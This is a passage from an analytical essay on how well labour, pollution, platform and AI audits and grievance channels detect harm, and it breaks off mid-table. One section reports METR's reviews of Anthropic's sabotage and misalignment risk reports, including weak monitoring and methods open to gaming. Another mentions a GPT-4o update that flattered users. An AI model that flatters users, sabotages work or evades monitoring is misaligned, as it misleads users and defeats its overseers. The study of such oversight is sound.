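Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, examined which violations auditors report by coding all 805 Fair Labor Association audit reports from 2002 to 2010, which listed 14,401 violations. The Association is an American body that companies, universities and non-governmental organisations govern together. It grew out of talks that the Clinton administration convened in 1996, which trade unions left after companies refused a living wage and fully independent monitoring. The Association began work without the unions in 1999. It pays auditing firms to inspect a random sample of its members' suppliers, about 3 per cent a year, and posts the reports online without naming the factories.

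Health and safety accounted for 40 per cent of the violations, and pay, benefits and working hours for 31 per cent. Freedom of association, which covers forming a union, bargaining collectively and striking, accounted for 5 per cent. Anner also coded the 19 complaints from workers' representatives and other outsiders that the Association investigated in the same years, and freedom of association was the most common subject.

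| Subject | Share of violations in audits | Share of violations in complaints | Corrected in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 40% | 13% | 79% |
| Harassment and discrimination | 8 to 9% | 16% | 72% and 66% |
| Freedom of association | 5% | 32% | 38.5% |

The correction rates come from the Association, which began revisiting factories in 2007 and counted partial corrections as successes. The average rate for the ten subjects other than freedom of association was 72.18 per cent. Even the better rates somewhat overstate the factories' progress. In 2010 the Association confirmed 126 completed health and safety corrections, but in the same factories it found 47 new violations and 36 old ones that nobody had dealt with.

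Shares like these could mislead, because auditors would rightly report few violations of the right to form a union if unions were thriving in the factories that the Association inspected. Anner tested this by comparing the audit results with two sets of country ratings that labour rights experts had compiled. The two expert ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the audit results correlated with them at only 0.16 and 0.31. Both sets of experts placed Guatemala among the worst countries for labour rights, yet in nine years the Association's auditors reported no violations of freedom of association there. They also reported none in Sri Lanka, Jordan or the Dominican Republic. In 2004 they found no cases of blacklisting of union members anywhere in the world, although the US State Department had strong evidence of it in Central American export zones that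 year.

The complaints are weaker evidence, because there were only 19 and union organisers naturally complain about attacks on unions. More than half came from Central America and the Caribbean, where workers had long-standing ties to foreign campaigners. Three came from China and none from Vietnam, although the two countries made up over half of the members' sourcing by number of workers.

### Why auditors miss process rights

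Inspectors can check outcome standards, such as those for fire exits, toilets and pay, against a rule or a number. But a factory can violate process rights, such as the right to form a union or to be free from discrimination, without leaving evidence in the building or the payroll. A manager who wants to stop a union can intimidate its organisers, or promote them and raise their pay. Each act has an innocent explanation. Anner argues that only the pattern over time reveals the purpose, and that an auditor on a short visit does not see a pattern or have time to earn workers' trust.

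An auditor in Indonesia had the same difficulty with discrimination. Workers told him that managers were ending the contracts of pregnant women, but the women had left before he arrived, and he could not confirm the story well enough to report it. Similarly, the evidence that a hiring tool is biased lies with applicants the employer never met.

Audits and worker surveys differ most on sexual harassment. In Bangladesh, 30 per cent of workers surveyed by ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Its audits there recorded inhumane treatment, a category that also covers verbal and physical abuse, at a rate of 0.18 per cent. In India the figures were 28 and 0.8 per cent. The gap is far too wide to be explained by differences in counting, though many workers can witness one incident and an audit may record a whole factory's problem once. If three workers in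 ten have seen or suffered harassment, an auditor who interviews ten at random has a 97 per cent chance of speaking to at least one of them. The auditors were almost certainly meeting workers who knew of harassment but did not tell them. ELEVATE has acknowledged that audits "are not designed to capture" harassment and forced labour.

Anner believes incentives matter as well as method. Companies paid about two-thirds of the Association's membership dues, which made up most of its $4.35 million income in 2010, and a company that found the Association too strict could leave for a laxer scheme. Preventing a fire or a child labour scandal protects a brand, but a strong union can raise a supplier's costs and stop production, and shoppers seldom ask whether a factory has one. In the 2002–2009 records Anner read, the Association never penalised a factory over freedom of association. It usually proposed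 a written policy or training, which will not stop a manager who is deliberately breaking a union. The Association replies that such violations are more complex than others and take longer to fix.

The audit data alone cannot decide between these explanations, because both an honest auditor with only two days and a compromised one would miss most campaigns against a union. A dispute over Russell Athletic, a sportswear company with factories in Honduras, offers better evidence on incentives. *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, Anner's shorter account of the research, describes two reports the Association received on the company. In one, a leading expert with ties to the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, confirmed the workers' claims and noted that auditors often interviewed workers with managers nearby. The other dismissed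 the claims. The Association accepted the second report, even though the first had found the violation, and left the workers to prove their case beyond doubt. Russell came under pressure only when a campaign by activists and students led more than a hundred universities to end their contracts with it.

Whether an inspector can find a harm in two days depends more on the records it leaves than on how many people share it. Auditors find a good deal of unpaid overtime, a diffuse harm, because it leaves traces in pay and time records. They mostly miss the sacking of union organisers, even though it is a serious, acute harm to an identifiable person.

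### Who pays and who inspects

To learn which audits to trust, Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the world's largest auditing firms, which asked not to be named. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, and comparing audits of the same factory removes the effect of its size, industry or general quality. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so stricter auditors were unlikely to be sent systematically to worse factories.

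The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and 4 per cent fewer when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before. All-female teams recorded 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7 per cent more, though the difference between all-female and mixed teams could be due to chance. Auditors told the researchers that women, who make up most of the factory workforce, speak more openly to other women. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses recorded about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two.

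These effects are real but modest. A buyer that took over paying for audits from its suppliers could expect auditors to record about three more violations for every five audits. Auditors recorded only 0.2 more violations on unannounced visits, which campaigners strongly recommend, than on announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeated audits had a much larger effect, with 2.8 fewer violations recorded at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Managers may have fixed the problems or learned what auditors look for, and we can't tell which from the number of recorded violations.

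Short and colleagues could only compare audits with each other, and had no measure of the conditions that auditors missed. If audits that buyers pay for also miss most harassment, an 8 per cent difference between them and audits that suppliers pay for is little help in estimating how much goes undetected. The study also left out the right to organise, because the firm's auditors interpreted it differently in different countries. Better teams and better payment arrangements help auditors find slightly more violations of outcome standards, but their effect on finding violations of process rights is unknown.

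### Rechecking the auditors in Gujarat

Pollution inspections in India made it possible to check audits against the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required the most polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost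 about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two nearly equal groups. They changed four things for one group and left the other as it was.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
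3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks on plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent of the rechecked readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, which made plants look legal but not suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

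In the group with the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to five or six in every hundred readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Six months after the last audits, the plants' average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other group, a moderate change relative to how widely readings vary between plants. The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most.

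The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the second group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and rechecks would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit. A buyer or regulator that could afford only one change might still start with rechecks, since nobody can reward accuracy without measuring it. Rechecking is also cheap for its effect, because if an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, there is an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one.

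The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks. The fall in pollution probably also depended on a regulator that punished offenders. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the study. Brands can punish suppliers too, but several auditing experts told Human Rights Watch that brands showed little commitment to helping factories fix the problems audits found.

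This is the most encouraging evidence in the audit record for diffuse harm. Air pollution spreads over a whole city, and no resident could trace a cough to one chimney. Auditors could find it because they could measure it at the chimney with an instrument, and a second person could repeat the measurement. Fear among workers who would like a union can't be measured that way, so the same reforms would do less for process rights.

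### Auditing platforms and AI developers

Governments and AI companies are now building their own audit systems, which differ in who pays, what auditors can access and how rechecking works. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce the risks that its ranking systems pose to people's rights. The platform must give them the relevant data and access to its premises. BSR had no such right when it assessed Facebook's impact in Myanmar, and it never learned how Facebook's ranking had affected the spread of hate speech.

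As in the old system in Gujarat, however, the company under audit hires and pays the auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and bars firms from auditing a platform to which they have recently sold related services. Such a ban would have ruled out the practice, described to Human Rights Watch, of auditing a factory cheaply and then selling it advice on passing. But a firm may audit the same platform for ten years in a row. The limit in Gujarat was three years, and false reporting was still widespread. The European Commission can investigate platforms and fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, so the auditors' findings could have consequences, as they did for plants in Gujarat. The Act does not provide for a second team to re-measure a random share of what the first team reported.

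AI developers face fewer rules and have invited reviewers in voluntarily. METR, a non-profit, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of their models' output for free. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared the public and unredacted drafts and other unpublished evidence. METR was franker afterwards than factory auditors can usually be about their clients. It said that it had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who set out to game them.

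In August 2026 Anthropic published a longer report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

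METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that the company had kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested, which is a good argument for letting reviewers see more than the public does.

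An auditor with more access has since faced limits on the evidence it could publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), who covered the announcement for a Japanese news site. In November METR published two assessments based on extensive unpublished data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models available in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October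 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its broadest conclusions, which is more than the auditor in Myanmar could do. But readers cannot check the reasoning and must rely on METR's reputation.

METR has an important advantage over social auditors because it does not depend on Anthropic's fees. As with factory audits, though, the company decides whether to let reviewers in and what the public may read. In the October review, METR worked from the company's own account, like an inspector who reads the personnel files without walking the factory floor. Nobody independently repeats a random sample of the company's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

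The comparison is weaker on the kinds of harm covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and METR's work on it deal with catastrophes, so neither would cover a slight bias in a hiring tool. Yet auditing such a bias is more like measuring chimney smoke than detecting union-busting, because a second auditor can repeat the calculation exactly from the tool's records. New York City already requires employers to commission bias audits before they use certain hiring tools. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor, paying from a common fund and having another firm rerun one audit in five on the same records. But an employer could leave out applicants or edit the log, as factories do when they keep a second set of books, so the regulator would need to take its sample directly from the system.

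Even complete records would not reveal every harm. Suppose the employer whose AI agent reads staff email gave an auditor every message the agent had processed and every answer it had given to a manager. The auditor could count how often managers asked who seemed unhappy, and check whether the agent named some groups of staff more than others. But if employees had stopped discussing a union by email because they suspected something was reading it, the log would not contain those conversations. To learn about this, the auditor would have to ask the employees, somewhere their managers could not hear.

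## Engagement with affected people

Employees keep some things out of their email, and they will tell an auditor or employer about them only if doing so is safe and seems likely to change something.

The OECD describes meaningful engagement as two-way, continuing and in good faith. It also has to come early, while what people say can still alter the decision. Suppose an employer is thinking of buying software that scores job applicants. It engages applicants if it asks disability groups, job centres and people it has turned down which questions would shut them out, while it can still pick another product or none, and then tells them what it did about their answers. If it signs the contract and then holds a meeting to explain the software, it is consulting after the fact, and participants can at most get a clearer explanation. A survey of how easy applicants found the online form is market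 research, which helps a company please its customers. The developer's customer is the employer, so the developer loses no sales if its software treats rejected applicants badly.

### Worker-led monitoring

In an ordinary social audit, workers take part only as interviewees, whereas in worker-led monitoring their organisations help run the whole scheme. These organisations negotiate the standards and sign a contract with the buyers that an arbitrator or court can enforce. The inspectors answer to a body that includes workers' representatives. Between inspections, workers who know their rights report problems the inspectors missed. If a supplier refuses to fix a problem, the buyers must stop ordering from it.

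The best-known example is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Workers at Rana Plaza saw cracks in the building the day before it collapsed in April 2013, but they had no power to act on what they knew, and managers ordered them back inside. After the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

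The contract bound the brands for five years. It also included independent inspections, published reports and repair plans for every factory, elected safety committees, training and a complaints channel (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*). Brands also promised to ensure that factories had money for repairs and to keep buying from them. That promise weakens the threat managers often make before an audit, that everyone will lose their jobs if the report is bad. Workers gained the right to refuse unsafe work, so someone who saw a crack could walk out without waiting for an inspector.

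Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, reported that the Accord had identified 131,953 high-risk fire, electrical and structural violations in the 1,621 factories it then covered, and had verified the correction of 97,235, about 74 per cent. The Accord had expelled 96 factories for failing to make repairs, which barred them from selling to any signatory brand. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group that signed the Accord as a witness, reported in the Accord's fourth year that no one had died from fire, electrical or structural hazards in any covered factory with a repair plan. Progress was slower on expensive work. In October 2017 fewer than a third of factories had fully installed and tested fire warning and sprinkler systems, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*.

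These figures come from the Accord's own engineers and from groups that helped set it up, which makes them weaker evidence than the independent rechecks in Gujarat. However, the Accord published its reports factory by factory, so a union could check a reported exit for itself.

The contribution of the unions' seats is harder to judge. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports that several US retailers refused to sign the Accord because unions took part and arbitrators could bind the buyers. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 companies that also inspected buildings and suspended factories that failed to comply. Five years after the Rana Plaza collapse, Accord factories had fixed about 84 per cent of their problems and Alliance factories 90 per cent, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. Of 754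 factories under the government's own programme, only 14 per cent had fixed more than half. Engineers and the threat of lost orders apparently got buildings repaired with or without unions, which is plausible because engineers can test a concrete column without consulting workers.

The contract with the unions may have done more to help the scheme survive. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its members joined a successor. Brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, 2021 and 2023 and extended it to Pakistan. *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026) reported a record 300 signatories in September.

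Workers' knowledge matters more when a harm is small and outsiders would not think to look for it. The Fair Food Program, founded by the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, has covered most of Florida's tomato growers since 2011. Pickers earn a set amount for each bucket. Crew leaders used to make them heap tomatoes above the rim, which the programme estimates cost them the pay for up to a tenth of their harvest. An auditor checking the payroll would have found nothing wrong, because it recorded the number of buckets correctly. The pickers knew about the overfilling, and the code they helped to write specifies how full a bucket has to be.

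Retailers and restaurant chains that join the programme sign a binding contract with the Coalition, pay a small premium that growers pass on to workers, and stop buying from growers that the programme suspends. Workers teach other workers about the code during paid hours. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, inspects the farms and aims to interview at least half the workers on each. The Council reports that forced labour and sexual assault have almost disappeared from participating farms, but it is judging its own programme without a comparison group. Still, a monitor that talks to half the workforce is less likely to miss harassment than one that talks to a few people near their manager.

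### A randomised trial of safety committees

Neither the Accord nor the Fair Food Program has a comparison group, but Boudreau's study does. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee. Each committee must have equal numbers of workers and managers, and must meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce the law. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its members' suppliers. Because it introduced the programme in stages, Boudreau could choose at random which factories went first. In 2017 and 2018, 41 factories started immediately and 43 waited. Together they employed nearly 92,000 people.

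The Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days. Each committee then wrote an action plan, and for six months its factory emailed evidence of each activity within a few days. Factories that repeatedly failed to do this moved closer to suspension by all 29 buyers. Researchers visited every factory before the programme began, about five months later, and nine or ten months after the first visit. They surveyed 20 randomly chosen workers, checked the committee's records and, on the later visits, inspected the floor with a safety checklist.

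Boudreau combined the results into indexes and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely factories normally differ. These are the effects at the second visit, for the 80 factories that stayed in the study:

| Index | All factories | Better-managed half | Worse-managed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Safety conditions and awareness | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
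| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.27 |

Boudreau calls the safety gains small. By the second visit, 56 per cent of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day was about 15 per cent lower in programme factories, though only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries, almost all of them minor, rose by about a quarter, which could be due to chance. Boudreau had expected that stronger committees might make workers more willing to report injuries. Wages, employment and output per hour did not measurably change.

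Most of the benefit went to the half of the factories whose managers already met workers often to discuss production, although the difference in safety between the two groups could be due to chance. In the worse-managed factories, workers became less satisfied, perhaps because they had learned that their employer would not cooperate with them. At the third visit, after the close monitoring had ended, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the gain in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant.

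The trial found little sign that workers had gained power. Committees met more often and kept longer minutes, but worker representatives did not report participating more, and other workers did not think the committee had more authority. Boudreau attributes the safety gains mainly to better communication between workers and managers. A company can therefore learn something useful by consulting people, even if it gives them no say, provided its managers usually listen. It also has to check that the consultation happened. At the second visit, 13 of 36 committees in the programme had never done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed one for all 13.

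Suppliers seem well aware that a union can bargain, whereas a safety committee makes recommendations. *Between Legitimacy and Cost* (Li, Kuruvilla and Bae, 2025) analyses 6,500 factory assessments that Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's private-sector arm, carried out in seven countries from 2015 to 2021. Suppliers violated the right to form a union less often than they violated a union's rights to operate and to bargain. Li and colleagues argue that suppliers comply with the requirements that earn them legitimacy and violate those that cost them money.

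Factories that respected the costlier rights also complied better with other employment standards, and effective bargaining had the strongest association with compliance. Bargaining may improve conditions, but well-run factories may also be more likely both to bargain and to pay people on time. Boudreau's results on management make that second explanation hard to dismiss. Inspectors also miss a good deal of union-busting, so they may have undercounted violations of the right to form a union.

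### Meta's Trusted Partners

Civil society leaders from Myanmar had to travel to California to warn Facebook about incitement. Its parent company, Meta, now gives selected organisations their own reporting channel, the Trusted Partner programme. In February 2023 the programme had 465 organisations in 122 countries, which sent about 1,000 cases a month. They report threats, incitement, hacked accounts and accounts Meta has closed by mistake, and Meta doesn't pay them for this work. Meta also relies on partners to judge the danger when it applies its rule on false claims that could lead to violence.

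Partners can find harm that automated filters and counts of deleted posts would miss. One of Meta's partners described posts inviting readers to "kiss" a named person, which everybody there understood to mean kill. The partner said it explained this to Meta, which was not interested. The account comes from *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, based on interviews and surveys with 24 partners. Internews is itself a partner and receives money from Meta for other work. Meta agreed to a joint review but later withdrew.

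Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for some replies, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews waited 232 days for an answer to a report about incitement against LGBT people. After the Russian invasion, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during the Tigray war. Partners who knew somebody at Meta often messaged them privately instead and got much better results. Meta objected that the sample was small and unrepresentative, but declined to give its average response time.

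Meta eventually published figures in 2025, after its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, recommended doing so. *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* reports that the share of cases resolved within five days rose from 69 per cent in the second quarter of 2022 to 81 per cent two years later, and that the median time fell from 1.02 days to 0.87.

Those figures are more compatible with Internews's findings than they look. At 1,000 cases a month, the average partner sends about 26 a year. If 31 per cent of those cases take more than five days, that partner has about eight slow cases a year, even though the median is a day. Meta gives its regional results by continent, so they don't show whether cases from Ethiopia still take longer than cases from Ukraine. The figures also don't measure how often Meta's decisions were right. In one case, a partner reported posts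 falsely linking a man to the Islamic State, and Meta replied that the posts broke no rules. Meta removed them after the man was killed and the partner sent it the news report.

Partners had little influence on design either. In 2018 some of them told Meta that reporting by email was unsafe in their countries and gave it a list of what they needed. According to one, Meta did not discuss the list with them and returned only when it had a working prototype. Five years later that partner barely used the tool, but Meta cited it to Internews as evidence of "deep consultation". Another partner proposed that both sides approve the notes of every consultation, so that Meta could not claim support that partners had not given.

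### The costs of taking part

The partners were frustrated mostly because their staff read threats and watched violent videos, often aimed at their own communities, and then heard nothing back. Two of the partners interviewed had stopped reporting. When people give up, the company receives fewer reports, which a careless manager could mistake for less harm.

Charities, and the public aid agencies that fund many of them, were in effect paying for part of Meta's monitoring. Some partners wanted Meta to pay them, while others feared that taking its money would make it harder to criticise the company. Meta said it had donated to about half its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but none of the partners interviewed had received a donation. A common fund that the company pays into but does not control, like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors, would partly address the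 concern about independence.

Reporting can also be dangerous. Some partners work under governments that are behind the posts they report, and they worried that Meta staff who deal with those governments might see who had complained. Trade unionists in Bangladesh face a similar risk from their employers. Publishing findings without revealing who supplied them is easier in a factory with 2,000 workers than in a country with only one partner.

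Someone also has to decide who represents affected people. Most countries in Meta's programme have only one or two partners, and Meta chooses them. A journalists' organisation may understand threats to reporters very well but know little about what happens to domestic workers. Factories usually rely on elections, which need checking. The Alliance often found that managers had not allowed proper elections to the bodies that appoint worker representatives, and it had to arrange new ones. One factory in Boudreau's trial had a committee made up entirely of managers, who sent workers to pose as members when the researchers came. People who use a chatbot or have been scored by an algorithm have no electorate to choose their representatives, and a company that picks its own advisers will be tempted to pick ones who agree with it.

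### Changing AI systems already in use

Discussion of human rights in AI usually starts too late, after a system is in use and has done harm, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026). Panellists at a UN side event in July 2026 said that most AI products reaching Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere, and that due diligence becomes a compliance exercise completed before the product arrives, with human rights an afterthought. Pria Chetty, who represented Research ICT Africa, argued that a product can comply fully where it was designed and still fail the community that receives it. Engagement with affected people therefore has to start early in each new place, as well as early in the design.

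It is hard to find cases from 2025 and 2026 in which affected people got a developer or deployer to change a live AI system, and the clearest ones began with public complaints. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users quickly posted examples of it flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. By its own account, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had plenty of market research, but the expert testers who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off could not stop the launch.

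In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to undress women in photographs. Many of these women had never used Grok. They complained publicly, but Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked the chatbot and regulators elsewhere were investigating, so it is impossible to say how much the complaints achieved by themselves.

Both chatbots did harm that people could see. A woman could recognise her own altered photograph, but an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool sees only the rejection. Yang reports a warning that people affected by AI agents may likewise struggle to identify, document or contest the harm. Asking them whether the system was fair would produce mostly guesses. The employer can tell applicants that software scored them and talk to organisations that see many cases, such as job centres and disability charities. It can also show a panel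 of past applicants the pass rates for different groups and ask them which gaps need explaining and which other groups to compare.

The Accord is a useful precedent. Garment workers could not see that a column was too weak to hold up the floor above, so engineers tested it, the Accord published the result, and the workers could refuse to work beneath it. But those workers shared a building and some had a union, while rejected applicants have usually never met. An applicant who refuses to let the software score them may no longer be considered for the job.

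## Grievance mechanisms and what complaint numbers reveal

A rejected applicant who suspects that software treated her unfairly can still complain if the employer or developer has given her a way to do so. The Guiding Principles expect companies to run or join such a channel, and Ruggie gave it two purposes. It provides early warning, because a company that looks for patterns in its complaints can find problems it should fix for everyone. It also provides remedy directly and quickly, before a harm grows or leads to a strike or lawsuit. People need not show a human rights violation to use the channel, since a minor grievance may be the earliest sign of a serious one.

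A company might settle every complaint it receives through a grievance mechanism generously and still learn almost nothing about the harm it causes, if most of the people it harmed never complained.

Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism.

1. Legitimate: the people it serves trust it, and somebody answers for the fair handling of cases.
2. Accessible: those people know that it exists, and they get help if language, cost, distance or fear of reprisals stands in their way.
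3. Predictable: it has a clear procedure, a rough time for each stage and a known range of outcomes.
4. Equitable: complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
5. Transparent: its operators keep the parties informed and publish enough about its performance to earn confidence.
6. Rights-compatible: its outcomes and remedies accord with international human rights.
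7. A source of continuous learning: its operators use past cases to improve it and to prevent further harm.
8. Based on engagement and dialogue: affected people have a say in its design, and the parties try to settle by talking.

The last criterion applies only to company-level channels, while the other seven apply to every grievance mechanism outside the courts. Accessibility matters most for early warning because the other criteria mainly concern what happens after somebody has complained.

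### From harm to complaint

Several things have to happen before a harm becomes a complaint, and the expected number of complaints is the product of the steps:

Expected complaints = people exposed × share harmed × share who recognise the harm and its source × share who know the channel × share willing to use it

Each share applies only to the people remaining after the previous step. The hypothetical example below compares a slight harm in a service with one million users with a grave harm to 100 people.

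| Step | Diffuse harm | Acute harm |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 20,000 (2% of 1,000,000) | 100 |
| Recognise the harm and its source | 4,000 (20%) | 90 (90%) |
| Know the channel | 400 (10%) | 45 (50%) |
| Are willing to use it, and complain | 20 (5%) | About 22 (50%) |

The company receives about the same number of complaints about each problem, though one has harmed 200 times as many people as the other. A manager who ranked problems by number of complaints would rank them equally. The acute cases would probably also sound more serious, so she would deal with them first and might never get to the other problem.

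Trends in complaints are no easier to interpret. If complaints about the diffuse harm fall from 20 to 10 over a year, the company may have halved the harm, from 2 per cent of users to 1 per cent. The same fall could mean that users have lost faith in the channel, and that the share of those who know about it and are willing to use it has dropped from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Complaints can also rise while harm falls. If the company halves the harm and raises awareness of the channel from 10 to 40 per cent, it will receive 40 complaints instead of 20, and a bonus scheme that rewards low numbers would penalise the managers responsible. Chance makes small changes even harder to interpret. A service that expects 20 complaints a month will, by chance, receive between 12 and 29 in about 19 months out of 20.

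In principle, the company could estimate how many people were harmed by dividing the number of complaints by the last three shares multiplied together. With the figures above, 20 complaints divided by 0.001 gives the right answer, 20,000 people. But if the true value of each share could be half or double the company's guess, the same 20 complaints could mean anything from 2,500 to 160,000 harmed people. The company can narrow this range by asking a random sample of users whether they know where to complain and whether they would. A survey cannot measure recognition this way, because people who have not noticed a harm will not report it in a survey either.

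The formula also leaves out people who complain on behalf of others. One letter from a union may represent a thousand workers, so a company should check who sent each complaint before counting them.

### What workers know and what they fear

The best evidence on the middle steps comes from companies that borrow from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. Since 2006 the IFC has required its clients to meet social and environmental standards, including respect for workers' right to organise. Cradden, Graz and Pamingle (2015), in *Governance by Contract?*, studied 145 client companies in eight countries and obtained survey answers from 55. Of the workers they interviewed, 95 per cent did not know their employer had made any commitment on workers' organisations.

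Workers cannot complain about a broken promise they have never heard of. The figure measures knowledge of the promise, not of a complaints channel, but workers had little chance of finding the channel either. The IFC's standards did not come with a formal complaints procedure that workers could use directly. Workers could write to the IFC's ombudsman, who would try to broker a settlement. If that failed, the ombudsman could order an audit of the IFC's supervision, but not of the employer's conduct. Unions could also use an online system that the IFC had agreed with global union bodies. That system had received about 30 complaints, and the IFC's sustainability web page did not link to it.

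The IFC could have closed part of this gap when it told clients what to fix. It published labour-related fixes, other than safety measures, for 64 of the companies. It told 23 of these companies to set up or review a grievance procedure, but only three to inform employees about the right to organise and bargain.

Fear of reprisals reduces complaints further. Of 297 workers who answered questions about unions, 42, in 17 companies, knew of colleagues whom the employer had punished or threatened over union membership or activity. These 42 were 22 per cent of those who gave a definite answer, and 24 of the workers knew of dismissals. Workers at a Turkish car-parts maker told Cradden and colleagues that labour courts had repeatedly linked dismissals to union membership, and that the company had paid the fines and refused to take anyone back. The researchers could not corroborate the workers' accounts,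 but rumours of reprisals discourage complaints almost as much as actual reprisals do.

Cradden and colleagues trace the problem to the employer making its promise in a loan contract with the IFC. Only the IFC can enforce the promise, so the workers it is supposed to benefit have no claim of their own.

### Six mechanisms compared

Many industries have bodies in which companies set rules together with campaigners, unions or others, and some of these bodies hear complaints. *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Harrison and Wielga, 2023) found 26 that did. Twenty of them published nothing about the claims they received, which left six to study. Organisations that publish their cases are probably more careful than those that do not, so the results may make the field look better than it is.

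For each of the six mechanisms, the researchers logged every published human rights complaint and its outcome, and interviewed at least one representative. They then tried to contact the complainants in cases where a mechanism reported a remedy, but this was possible for only two of the six.

| Mechanism | Industry | Complaints | Adjudicated complaints that brought some remedy |
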